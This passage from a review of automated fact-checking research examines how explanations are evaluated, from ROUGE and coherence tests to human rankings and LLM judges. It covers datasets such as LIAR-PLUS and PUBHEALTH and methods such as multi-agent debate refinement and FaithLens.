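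The extraction model's summary contains only things Rubio said. The joint model's summary includes the 699,924 cancellations and the fact that they make up slightly more than half. It omits Sherman's remark that the official chart lists these trials as cancelled, not defaulted. A reader who missed the difference between the two words would conclude that Rubio was right.

Atanasova and colleagues reasonably consider the joint summary the more useful of the two, although it has the lower ROUGE score. They attribute the lower score to irrelevant sentences in the gold justification, which the extraction model learned to imitate. In the case of Sherman's article, the gold justification is also missing relevant sentences. The version in the dataset has only two sentences, a question about how Rubio fared on his numbers and a restatement of what he said. Sherman's conclusion had three more, which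 gave the 51 per cent, explained that not all of the cancelled trials had defaulted, and stated the rating. The filter was bound to delete the last one because it contains the words "Half True", but the other two are missing as well.

A summary could match this reference perfectly without giving any reason for the verdict. The joint model scored lower because its output included the figure that Sherman had checked.

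### Why ROUGE does not track coverage

Even with an intact reference, ROUGE measures word overlap rather than coverage. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, took news summaries in which experts had marked each unit of meaning and checked which word matches ROUGE-1 counted. On average, at most 25 per cent of the score came from phrases that expressed the same information. Much of the rest came from function words such as "the", and from nouns that any two summaries on one topic would share. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object, which come closer to a shared statement, made up only about 2 per cent of the score on one dataset and 7 per cent on another.

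They conclude that ROUGE mostly shows whether two summaries discuss the same topic. This is a particular problem in fact-checking, because sentences for and against a claim are about the same topic. For example, Rubio's assertion and Sherman's correction both mention modifications, the figure of 1.3 million and "over half".

Newer measures have not clearly solved the problem. BERTScore compares word vectors, so it can match synonyms, but Deutsch and Roth traced only 15 per cent of its score to phrases with the same information. Ten other automatic measures also agreed more closely with ROUGE than with the experts' comparison of content. Russo and colleagues observe that a fact-checking system can gain points even more easily by repeating the claim.

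Some later work uses a language model to grade explanations instead, which avoids the dependence on shared wording. *REFLEX* (2025), a system tested on claims from PolitiFact and other sources, has ChatGPT rate explanations for misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. But its misleadingness rating concerns whether an explanation is consistent with the verdict, and an explanation can be consistent with a verdict while omitting most of the reasons for it.

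### How three annotators ranked the explanations

ROUGE compares only words, so Atanasova and colleagues also had people evaluate the explanations. For each of 40 claims drawn at random from the test set, they showed three annotators the gold justification and both models' summaries, unlabeled and in random order. The annotators ranked the three explanations from first to third on four criteria, with ties allowed. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better, and a measure of how much the annotators agreed.

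| Criterion | Gold justification | Extraction model | Joint model | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.1 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

The joint model ranked better than the extraction model on coverage and overall quality, the reverse of the ROUGE result. The extraction model had a very small lead on the other two criteria.

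The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. For rankings, a difference between first and third place counts as a larger disagreement than one between first and second. Atanasova and colleagues cite 0.67 as the lower end of the range that researchers usually accept. An alpha of 0.26 for coverage means that the annotators disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance. On contradiction, they disagreed more than they would have by chance.

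The researchers suggest that annotators differed in how readily they declared ties, and the averages support this. Without ties, an annotator's three average ranks must add up to 6. For coverage, the sums are 5.45 and 5.74 for the first two annotators but only 3.97 for the third, who must have tied explanations very often.

The wording of the contradiction criterion may also have caused problems. It requires that an explanation contain nothing "contradictory to the claim and the fact check". But a good explanation of a false verdict has to contradict the claim, so an annotator who followed the instruction literally would rank it lower. One of the three annotators ranked the gold justifications worst on this criterion, with an average rank of 2.18, while the other two gave them 1.13 and 1.03. The extraction model's small lead on this criterion is therefore weak evidence that its explanations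 are less contradictory.

The coverage result is more credible than you would expect from its alpha. Alpha depends on whether annotators gave the same ranks to the same explanations, and they often did not. But each of the three annotators gave the joint model a better average rank for coverage, by 0.21, 0.32 and 0.08 of a place. On overall quality, two favored the joint model and the third favored the extraction model. With three annotators, 40 claims and no significance test, the study is moderate evidence that the joint model has better coverage and rather weak evidence that it has better overall quality.

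Agreement was also low in later work. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) adapted the same ranking method for explanations of why a model is unsure, with 40 claims and 12 participants. It measured agreement with Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is complete agreement), and 18 of the 20 values it reports were below 0.16. For coverage, the values ranged from 0.018 to 0.494, depending on the set of claims. The study attributes the low agreement to the complexity of the task and to individual differences. To judge coverage, readers have to decide which points matter, and two careful readers of the article on Moore could easily disagree about whether the family crisis does.

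### Guessing the verdict from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues ran a second test that did not involve ranking explanations. Annotators read a claim with one explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false, or said that the explanation gave too little information to tell. Two annotators judged each explanation.

| Explanation | Both right | Both wrong | Both found too little information | Disagreed |
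|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold justification | 40% | 6% | 6.5% | 47% |
| Joint model | 30% | 9% | 19% | 42.5% |
| Extraction model | 24% | 11% | 25% | 40% |

This tests coverage better than a ranking does, because an explanation that lacks the decisive point should leave readers unable to answer or lead them to the wrong answer. Both outcomes were less common with the joint model's explanations than with the extraction model's. When two annotators agreed on "true" or "false", they were right 77 per cent of the time with the joint model's explanations, 68 per cent with the extraction model's and 86 per cent with the gold justifications.

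The lead is consistent with the coverage rankings but not large. The percentages fit a total of 80 explanations per model, which would make the difference between 30 and 24 per cent five explanations.

Both annotators could infer the verdict from only 40 per cent of the gold justifications, even though professional journalists wrote them. The missing sentences must account for some of this, as the Rubio example suggests. The choice between true and false also doesn't suit claims that PolitiFact rated half-true, since a reader may understand the explanation perfectly and still have no right answer to pick. When the annotators chose from all six ratings, both were right for only 21 per cent of gold justifications, 16 per cent of the joint model's explanations and 14 per cent of the extraction model's.

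The annotators agreed most about the extraction model's explanations, even though these were not the best, partly because they could often agree that an explanation was uninformative.

### Whose verdict the sentences explain

Both tests with people concern PolitiFact's rating. In the guessing task, an answer counted as right if it matched that rating, whatever the model had predicted. The joint model's macro F1 of 0.323 implies that many of its ratings were wrong. For those claims, a summary that led readers to PolitiFact's rating would count as a success, although it would explain the model's rating poorly.

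The study therefore does not test model faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues show that learning the two tasks together slightly improved the verdicts and probably improved the coverage of the explanations, which indicates that the tasks share useful information. But the joint model may not have relied on the four sentences it displayed, because its verdict also draws on the rest of the report. A deletion test like ERASER's could have checked this by removing the four sentences and predicting the rating again. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), lists faithfulness to a model's underlying reasons among the requirements for methods that explain its predictions. The training for faithfulness that she and her colleagues tried on FEVER in 2021 was a step towards meeting that requirement.

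The copied sentences also read badly, because words such as "that" and "those" often refer to text that wasn't copied. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) tried to fix this in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* by editing phrases in the extracted explanations. Other researchers switched to generating summaries in new words.

A larger limitation is that the system starts from a finished fact-check. A journalist has already found the sources, judged their reliability and often stated a conclusion in the body of the text, as PolitiFact did about Sebring's cherry-picking. LIAR-PLUS removes the closing summary but not these remarks. Such text is easy to recognise. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) presents a classifier that sorts evidence into credible, unreliable and already fact-checked. It labelled 98.5 per cent of LIAR-PLUS justifications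 as already fact-checked, along with 83.6 per cent of the evidence snippets in another dataset built from PolitiFact and Snopes articles.

A system checking a new claim would have no such text to copy from. Atanasova and colleagues say the obvious next step is producing explanations from ordinary web pages. In Rubio's case, such a system would have found the news coverage and the inspector general's chart of cancelled trials fairly easily. But Sherman learned what the cancellations meant by asking the Treasury, whose spokesman then pointed her to the data.

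## PUBHEALTH: generated summaries of health fact-checks

Sentences copied from a medical article keep its vocabulary, which is a drawback for readers without medical training. In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) therefore trained a model to write its explanations in new words. This is the text-generating system in their survey of ten systems. They also built a dataset of health claims, PUBHEALTH, and defined three kinds of coherence that a good explanation should have.

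### The claims and their explanations

PUBHEALTH contains 11,832 claims, though the version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has 12,288. The claims come from five fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, from the news agencies Associated Press and Reuters, and from Health News Review, a site that rates health journalism. Kotonya and Toni reduced 141 ratings to four verdicts. Their counts for each source add up to 6,176 true claims, 3,570 false, 1,738 mixture and 348 unproven.

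About a third of the claims, 4,103, are news agency headlines that no fact-checker had examined. Kotonya and Toni assumed these were true and used the opening paragraph of each story as the gold justification. For the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", the justification says that a man who blamed tainted heparin for the deaths of his wife and son had urged lawmakers to protect patients. This adds detail but gives no reason to believe the headline.

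The entries from Health News Review have a different problem, because their labels come from star ratings of news stories. Kotonya and Toni turned two stars or fewer into "false", three into "mixture", and four or five into "true", so an accurate headline on a poor news story can be labelled "false".

The fact-checking sites supply better examples. Snopes gave a mixed rating to the claim that expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic. It explains under "What's true" that mould can cause fatal allergic reactions, and under "What's false" that a mix is not dangerous to healthy people just because its date has passed.

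### A classifier and a separate summariser

A classifier ranks the article's sentences by similarity to the claim and predicts the verdict from only the top five. The best version uses SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers. It classified 70 per cent of the test claims correctly, with a macro F1 of 70.5.

Another model generates the explanation from the claim and the whole article. It is first trained to extract sentences, then trained further to write summaries in new words. The finished model outputs only the summary, so readers can't see which sentences it drew on. Kotonya and Toni trained a health version on PUBHEALTH and a general version on fact-checks and news about other subjects. The health version had slightly higher ROUGE scores.

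The summariser never receives the classifier's verdict, so replacing the classifier with one that always gave the opposite answer would not change the summaries. For the 30 per cent of test claims that the classifier got wrong, an accurate summary would contradict the verdict. Kotonya and Toni left making the summaries and verdicts compatible to future work. Their later paper, *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024), requires any explanation to include the prediction, at least implicitly.

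One of their examples shows how badly the rewriting could go. The false claim is that under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital care for patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The gold justification denies this. The general version also denies it, but then puts the statement that no provision sets an upper age limit under the heading "What's false", so a reader who trusts the heading will conclude that the law does set a limit. The health version's summary begins by denying something the claim didn't say, that the law makes Medicare admit patients once they have paid a deductible. Its next two sentences are about age limits, and it never addresses the claim's main point, admission by a primary care physician.

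### Three kinds of coherence

Kotonya and Toni considered ROUGE an incomplete measure, partly because their gold justifications came from such different sources. They proposed tests based on textual entailment instead. In these tests, C is the claim, e₁ to eₙ are the sentences of the explanation, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

- Strong global coherence requires every sentence to entail the claim: eᵢ ⊨ C for every i.
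- Weak global coherence requires that no sentence contradict the claim: there is no i for which eᵢ ⊨ ¬C.
- Local coherence requires that no two sentences contradict each other: there are no i and j for which eᵢ ⊨ ¬eⱼ.

An entailment model can check all three without a gold justification. For global coherence, it takes each sentence of the explanation as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. For local coherence, it compares the sentences in pairs. One failed sentence or pair fails the whole explanation, so longer explanations have more chances to fail.

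Kotonya and Toni ran three entailment models on the whole test set. They also asked five people to judge the explanations of 25 claims. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed.

| Property | Explanation | People | Entailment models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global | Gold justification | 76.8 | 1.3–8.7 |
| | General version | 53.6 | 0.5–8.3 |
| | Health version | 60.4 | 0.6–7.6 |
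| Weak global | Gold justification | 98.4 | 75.9–87.6 |
| | General version | 88.8 | 76.4–89.5 |
| | Health version | 76.8 | 76.2–89.7 |
| Local | Gold justification | 65.6 | 52.1–55.2 |
| | General version | 58.1 | 48.0–51.3 |
| | Health version | 59.3 | 60.1–64.6 |

People and models disagree completely on strong coherence. The models' judgments probably fit the definition better, because few explanations contain only sentences that each prove the claim. People seem to have judged the explanation as a whole, since one of the printed questions asks which verdict they would give "taking into account the entire explanation". *RU22Fact* (2024), a study of claims about the war in Ukraine, reused the three properties and again found entailment models a poor substitute for people on strong coherence.

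The entailment models are little help in telling good explanations from bad ones on weak and local coherence, although Kotonya and Toni conclude that they are reliable for both. The models' percentages are closer to the human ones on these measures, but their rankings often differ. On weak coherence, people scored the gold justifications almost 22 points higher than the health version, while the gap was no more than four points for any model, and two of the three scored the health version slightly higher. On local coherence, all three models scored the health version above the gold justifications, the reverse of the human ranking.

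The human scores are not very reliable either. Raters' agreement on yes-or-no questions about the general version's explanations was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.06. Kotonya and Toni call for a larger study. They also report that training on health claims improved the quality of the explanations, although human raters judged their weak coherence to be worse.

### Explanations of false claims

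Strong and weak coherence measure whether an explanation agrees with the claim, although an explanation is supposed to support the verdict. When the claim is true, agreeing with it and supporting the verdict are much the same. A good explanation of a false claim usually has to contradict the claim, so it would fail both definitions.

Kotonya and Toni dealt with this by adding a rule. If the claim is false and the explanation contradicts it, they count the relation as neutral. This stops good explanations from failing weak coherence, but it also means that every explanation of a false claim passes the automatic test, whatever it contains, because sentences that support the claim or ignore it were already acceptable. About 30 per cent of the claims in PUBHEALTH are false.

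The rule does not help with strong coherence, where a neutral sentence still fails. An explanation of a false claim can pass only if it defends the claim. Mixed verdicts get no exemption, so the Snopes explanation about cake mix fails weak coherence because it denies part of the claim, which a mixed verdict requires.

It would be better to test whether the explanation supports the verdict. The 2024 framework is a step toward such a test because it treats an explanation as a set of arguments for or against the prediction. In its example, the claim is that the King of the United States lives in the White House, and the argument that the country has no king supports the prediction "refuted". Kotonya and Toni give no experimental results for this framework.

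### What a coherent explanation can get wrong

None of the three properties compares the explanation with the evidence. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from its tests of language models on PUBHEALTH. The false claim is that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert programme, which broadcasts alerts about missing children, because of the government shutdown. Given the verdict "false" and a summary of the article, a language model repeated the claim word for word as its entire explanation. This explanation is coherent by all three definitions because its only sentence entails the claim, does not contradict it, and has no other sentence to contradict.

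Irrelevant text does nearly as well on the coherence tests. For example, the dataset includes a claim that a supplement called InteliGEN can boost brain function, but the claim's gold justification is about bushfires in Australia, apparently because of a scraping error. The justification passes weak and local coherence because it has nothing to do with the supplement.

Coherence checks also fail to detect omissions. The health version's summary of the Medicare claim leaves out the decisive fact and garbles the law, but it passes weak coherence because the claim is false. Coherence can therefore catch some contradictions, but it doesn't measure coverage or faithfulness to the evidence.

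### Extracted and rewritten explanations

In 2023, Russo and colleagues compared copying sentences with rewriting them on two datasets of their own. LIAR++ has 6,451 PolitiFact claims with explanations of about 114 words, and FullFact has 1,838 claims from the British fact-checker of that name with explanations of about 30 words. The extractive method copied the sentences most similar to the claim, while the abstractive method had one of four language models rewrite such sentences. The table shows ROUGE-2 scores, with the best of the four models in each case.

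| Explanation | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the article | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Sentences most similar to the claim | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| Rewritten, without training on fact-checks | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Rewritten, after training on articles | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Rewritten, after training on articles and claims | 26.1 | 14.4 |

Rewriting scored higher than copying sentences only after training on similar fact-checks, and the gain was about ten points on LIAR++ but only three on FullFact. Style may account for much of the difference. PolitiFact's explanations tend to open by restating the claim and close by stating the rating, and a trained model can imitate both. When Russo and colleagues trained models on LIAR++ and tested them on FullFact, the best score was 10.9, lower than for copied sentences. They attribute the drop to the difference in style, not to worse explanations.

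Their example from FullFact is the claim that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in Britain. The gold justification explains that these were deaths and possible side effects reported after vaccination, "not necessarily because of it". The copied sentences state that a free newspaper had made the claim and that just over 1,470 deaths had followed a vaccination, according to the medicines regulator. Both statements come from the article, but together they make the claim look true. The rewritten version explains that a death after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it, but it begins by calling the claim "technically correct", which the gold justification does not do.

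Rewriting also introduced errors that copying could not. The trained models occasionally ended the explanation of a true claim with "we rate this statement as false", because that sentence was so common in the training data. This error barely lowers the ROUGE score. Russo and colleagues did not have people evaluate the explanations, so their results show which method imitates journalists better but not whether it also informs readers better.

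### Language models on PUBHEALTH

A year later, Zarharan and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4 and the much smaller open model Vicuna-13B. In one task the model had to explain a correct verdict it was given, and in another it had to produce the verdict and explanation together, unlike the 2020 system, which produced them completely separately. The researchers gave some models no examples, gave some a few in the prompt, and trained some further on PUBHEALTH.

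Five annotators then spent about 250 hours judging explanations of 52 claims. Unlike the coherence tests, their criteria included whether the explanation left out important information from the article and whether it added information found in neither the article nor the claim. They also chose the verdict the explanation suggested. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test. An explanation passed "Content" if it had no missing or extra information and led the annotator to the correct verdict.

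| Explanation | Weak coherence | Content | All seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples, given the verdict | 92.7 | 76.9 | 36.5 |
| Vicuna, a few examples, own verdict | 86.0 | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| Vicuna, further training, given the verdict | 94.0 | 36.5 | 25.0 |
| Gold justification | 93.0 | 25.0 | 19.2 |

The versions with the best coherence had the worst content, but coherence and content were practically unrelated across individual explanations. The correlations between the three coherence measures and the content result ranged from −0.08 to 0.09. GPT-4's low result on all seven criteria is less worrying than it looks, because it lost many points for repeating the claim.

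The poor result for the gold justifications doesn't mean that GPT-4 explains health claims better than journalists do. Half of these justifications contained information missing from the article, as did 65 per cent of those for true claims. One likely reason is the way the dataset was built. If the opening paragraph of a news story became the justification, its details may no longer appear in the text stored as the article. Zarharan and colleagues also suggest that journalists used other sources or their own knowledge. Some justifications are useless, such as the one for a claim about a shortage of intravenous bags, which is a single sentence about people who had told an unnamed man "similar stories".

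These flaws also affect any model trained on the texts. Further training gave the highest ROUGE scores, about 15 on ROUGE-2 compared with 7 or 8 for GPT-4 without examples, but it also taught the models to write like the gold justifications. In the table, a quarter of the trained Vicuna's explanations contained extra information, compared with 4 per cent of GPT-4's.

### Health claims since 2025

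Later researchers have mostly moved from measuring coherence to checking explanations directly against the verdict and the evidence. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) used a test set that includes 974 PUBHEALTH claims and checked whether the verdict stated in an explanation matched the system's own. Explanations that stated a verdict rarely contradicted the system's, so newer systems have largely fixed the mismatch that the 2020 design allowed. The study adds that this consistency does not prove that an explanation is medically faithful.

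Results on other health tasks support that caution. *LExT* (2025) scored medical explanations for plausibility and faithfulness, and found that general-purpose models were inconsistent in faithfulness but still tended to outperform models trained for medicine. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested answers to public health questions. Automated judges rated about 88 to 97 per cent of the answers from medium and large models as complete, but even the best model met the standard for faithfulness only 64 per cent of the time. Answers usually failed because they included retrieved guidance that the question did not call for, so the failure rate does not measure how often models invented statements.

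*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examined the reasons in more detail. The researchers gave 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-32B. Experts had already explained what was wrong with each claim. The researchers broke the models' explanations into lines of reasoning, each leading from the study's findings to a named fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. They accepted a line if it matched the experts' reasoning, or if the study supported it and it was relevant and sufficient for the verdict.

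| Model | False claims rejected | Claims with reasoning that matched the experts' | Lines of reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 32.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 15.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 8.3% | 86.9% |

The last column covers only explanations that reached the right verdict. Most of their reasoning was acceptable even though it seldom matched the experts', so comparing them with a single gold justification would have rejected many acceptable explanations. The labels may also account for part of the mismatch, because a match required naming the same fallacy, and the models agreed only moderately with one another on which fallacy applied.

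The acceptance rates may be too high because the three models themselves judged relevance and sufficiency. In addition, one of the researchers, who knew which model had written each explanation, rechecked the lines that had failed the comparison with the study. This recheck raised the share of lines counted as supported, by 12 to 32 percentage points depending on the model.

The models also rejected more of the claims when they had no study to read (85 per cent for GPT-5, 82 for Qwen and 77 for Claude). They may have memorised published fact-checks or tended to reject such claims anyway, so even an accurate objection to the study may not have led to the verdict. An explanation can also pass as sufficient with one valid criticism while omitting the flaw that the experts considered most important.

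## ChatGPT explanations checked against their evidence

Zarharan and colleagues found that GPT-4 seldom added information to its explanations of health claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the standard ChatGPT model, did much worse on political claims in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). People found at least one error in 80 per cent of the explanations it wrote from a plain prompt.

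Kim and colleagues use "faithful" to mean factually consistent with the evidence. The model received PolitiFact's verdict along with the claim and the evidence, so it only had to justify a conclusion a journalist had already reached. The study therefore doesn't address model faithfulness.

### Nine types of error

The claims come from PolitiHop, a dataset introduced by *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020). It contains 500 real-world claims, each with the pieces of evidence from a PolitiFact article that a reader must combine to reach the verdict. One claim is that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list about living in a nation "founded by geniuses but run by idiots". PolitiFact found no credible evidence that he did. It found web forums that credited Fritz Edmunds, and cited Snopes, which had traced the list to a February 2013 post on Edmunds's blog.

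Kim and colleagues use this claim to illustrate their error types. Intrinsic errors distort information in the evidence, while extrinsic errors add information that isn't in it. The examples below are shortened.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic entity | A garbled name, number or date | A web forum credited "Fritz Foxworthy" with the list |
| Extrinsic entity | A new name, number or date | A web forum credited Elon Musk |
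| Intrinsic event | A misreported event | PolitiFact found no credible evidence that a forum had credited Edmunds |
| Extrinsic event | An invented event | Foxworthy found that Edmunds had made the redneck jokes |
| Intrinsic noun phrase | A description attached to the wrong thing | "The original user" on web forums credited Edmunds |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | An invented description | "A mysterious user" on web forums credited Edmunds |
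| Reasoning coherence | Reasons that do not fit together or support the conclusion | While searching online, they found no evidence that he wrote this list "that touches on abortion" |
| Overgeneralisation | A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | Edmunds spread the rumour and blamed Foxworthy |
| Irrelevant evidence | A fact with no direct bearing on the claim | Foxworthy is famous for his redneck jokes |

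The last example is true, comes from the evidence, and helps to explain why people believed the list was his. The coherence example nearly copies PolitiFact's sentence, and it is hard to see what is wrong with it. An explanation can therefore fail this test without contradicting the evidence or adding to it. Kim and colleagues describe the 80 per cent as containing "hallucinated details", which is too strong for a set of error types that includes incoherence and irrelevance.

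The list has no entry for omissions, which need measures of their own. An explanation that never mentioned Edmunds could pass as fully faithful.

### Two debaters, a judge and a refiner

Kim and colleagues first tried self-refinement, in which one model lists the errors in its explanation and then rewrites it. The feedback was often imprecise and led to misguided changes. Their alternative, Multi-Agent Debate Refinement, divides the work among several roles, all played by language models:

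1. A model writes an explanation from a plain prompt.
2. Two debaters separately list its errors and suggest corrections. One works from the nine error types, and the other looks for anything that might make the explanation unfaithful.
3. A judge compares the two lists and ends the debate if they agree.
4. If they do not agree, each debater reads the other's list, adds errors it had missed and removes any it no longer considers valid. The judge then compares the lists again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
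5. A refiner receives both final lists and revises the explanation.

The models debate the feedback, whereas in the earlier method that inspired this one, by Du and colleagues, models revise their answers during the debate. Kim and colleagues expected two debaters with different instructions to catch errors that either might overlook. But their published prompts give both debaters the nine types, so the two may have worked more alike than the description suggests.

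The case study uses a claim that attributes a list to Foxworthy. The initial explanation stated that the claim "suggests" Foxworthy wrote the list and that there is no credible evidence he did. One debater objected that the claim falsely attributes the list to him rather than suggesting he wrote it. The other called "no credible evidence" too definite. After one exchange, the judge declared agreement, and the refiner changed "suggests" to "falsely suggests" and added "as of now".

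Neither objection identified a real mistake, although Kim and colleagues present this as a success. The claim does assert that Foxworthy wrote the list, and PolitiFact did report finding no credible evidence. A model instructed to find errors may list some even when there are none, and a second model may agree with it.

### Twenty explanations per method

Crowd workers checked every sentence of 20 explanations per method for each type of error. The methods included step-by-step reasoning.

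| Method | Explanations free of errors | Errors in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 (20%) | 25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 (5%) | 42 |
| Self-refinement | 4 (20%) | 32 |
| Debate | 6 (30%) | 17 |

Debate's lead over the plain prompt, 30 per cent against 20, is six explanations against four. Two equally good methods could easily differ by that much by chance. The fall from 25 errors to 17 is somewhat better evidence, but a few bad explanations can account for much of such a total. The error counts are also not adjusted for length, and longer explanations have more sentences that can contain errors. This may partly explain why step-by-step reasoning did so badly. Kim and colleagues call the improvement from debate significant but report no significance test.

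The annotations seem reasonably consistent. The workers' agreement with one of the researchers was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, although the qualification tests had already excluded workers whose answers differed a lot from the researchers' answers.

Self-refinement produced more errors than the plain prompt. This fits research which found that models revising their answers without outside feedback turn right answers into wrong ones at least as often as they correct wrong ones (reviewed in Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*).

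Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work among roles is a good use of extra computation. They gave the same evidence for 300 real-world claims to several procedures, all using the same 9-billion-parameter model. A single reading gave the correct verdict on 186 claims, and a majority vote over five readings on 196. In another procedure, two instances of the model proposed findings and a third audited them. It was right on only 164 claims, mainly because it often declined to decide. Using its verdict where it reached one, and the single reading's verdict otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts. Dividing the work among roles therefore improved accuracy no more than repeated readings did, with a similar amount of computation.

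These results are about verdicts, and debate may be more useful for finding errors in explanations. But Kim and colleagues did not compare debate with an alternative that uses as much computation, such as pooling feedback from several independent reviews, so the improvement could come from the extra reviews alone.

### GPT-4 Turbo as a judge

Human checks are slow, so Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the faithfulness of explanations from 1 to 5. It rated either the whole explanation or one sentence at a time, with or without the nine error types in its instructions. The last row shows how well each version's ratings agreed with people's.

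| Method | Whole text, no types | Whole text, with types | By sentence, no types | By sentence, with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.70 | 4.92 | 4.87 | 4.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.76 | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.91 |
| Self-refinement | 4.89 | 4.81 | 4.70 | 4.86 |
| Debate | 4.88 | 4.97 | 4.82 | 4.99 |
| Kendall's tau with people | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.150 |

All the average scores are close to the maximum. Step-by-step reasoning produced one error-free explanation in 20, yet it scored 4.96 in one version, higher than the plain prompt. Debate scored highest in only two of the four versions.

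Kendall's tau measures whether two sets of scores put things in the same order. It considers every possible pair of explanations. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people agree on which explanation is better, and discordant if they disagree. If there are no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.150 would mean that the judge ordered 57.5 per cent of pairs as people did and 42.5 per cent the other way round. A value of 0.008 is close to what chance would produce. Kim and colleagues used a variant called tau-c, which allows for ties.

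Judging one sentence at a time probably helped because most sentences in a faulty explanation are correct, so a single score for the whole text can miss one invented name. The list of error types specifies what the judge should look for. The human annotators had also worked sentence by sentence from the same list, so the version with the highest tau was the one that most closely matched their task. But the sample was small, and the differences between 0.105, 0.128 and 0.150 may be due to chance.

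The judge's instructions also differed from the annotators' by including a penalty for omitting crucial details. This could explain some of the disagreement about particular explanations, but it can't explain why the judge's scores were so high, because a penalty can only lower scores.

### Evaluators trained on human ratings

Both of these models are now several generations old, and researchers have since developed other ways to judge explanations. Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, trained small models to predict human ratings of explanations. They had language models write 2,621 explanations based on articles by fact-checkers such as Full Fact and the BBC. Three crowd workers from a pool of 41 rated each explanation. They judged, among other things, whether it contradicted the article or itself, whether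 it contained information absent from the article (a hallucination), and whether it was convincing.

All three workers gave the same answer about hallucination for only 12 per cent of explanations, and about contradiction of the article for 20 per cent. The researchers therefore kept only the workers who agreed with their peers more than 75 per cent of the time on average. They used ChatGPT to break any resulting ties on contradiction or hallucination.

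The results below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Accuracy would be misleading because an evaluator that never reported a hallucination would be right 94 per cent of the time.

| Question | Smaller evaluator | Larger evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the article | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.42 | 0.76 |
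| Contains a hallucination | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Is convincing | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The larger evaluator predicted the contradiction and hallucination labels fairly well, but neither evaluator could predict what people would find convincing. Such an evaluator can therefore help check whether explanations are faithful to their evidence, but not whether they are plausible.

The figures of about 0.7 are not comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's tau, although they look far better. Feher and colleagues chose short articles, between 1,000 and 2,500 characters, and many of their explanations are only a sentence or two. Removing the workers who disagreed most also made the labels easier to predict. Some of the labels came from ChatGPT, so the evaluators were trained partly to imitate another language model.

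Their data also show how much an error rate depends on the test. Only 6 per cent of their explanations counted as containing a hallucination, even though the models that wrote them were far older and smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had annotators check every sentence for nine kinds of error.

### Rewarding explanations that help another model

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that, like the judge, decides whether a document supports a statement. FaithLens also writes a short reason for each decision. For the sentence that credits Elon Musk with the list, a good reason would be that the evidence names only Edmunds.

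It learned first from examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Si and colleagues discarded examples with the wrong label, and those whose explanation did not make the correct label more probable to the model being trained. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a higher reward more likely. The reward was the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- FaithLens gives the correct label.
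- A "novice" model, an ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gives the correct label after reading the document, the statement and the explanation.
- The output has the right format.

FaithLens averaged an F1 score of 86.4 on 12 datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 82.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 76.1 for GPT-4o. Checking 1,200 statements cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Training without the novice's part of the reward lowered the F1 score only to 85.7 but lowered the rating of the explanations from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100.

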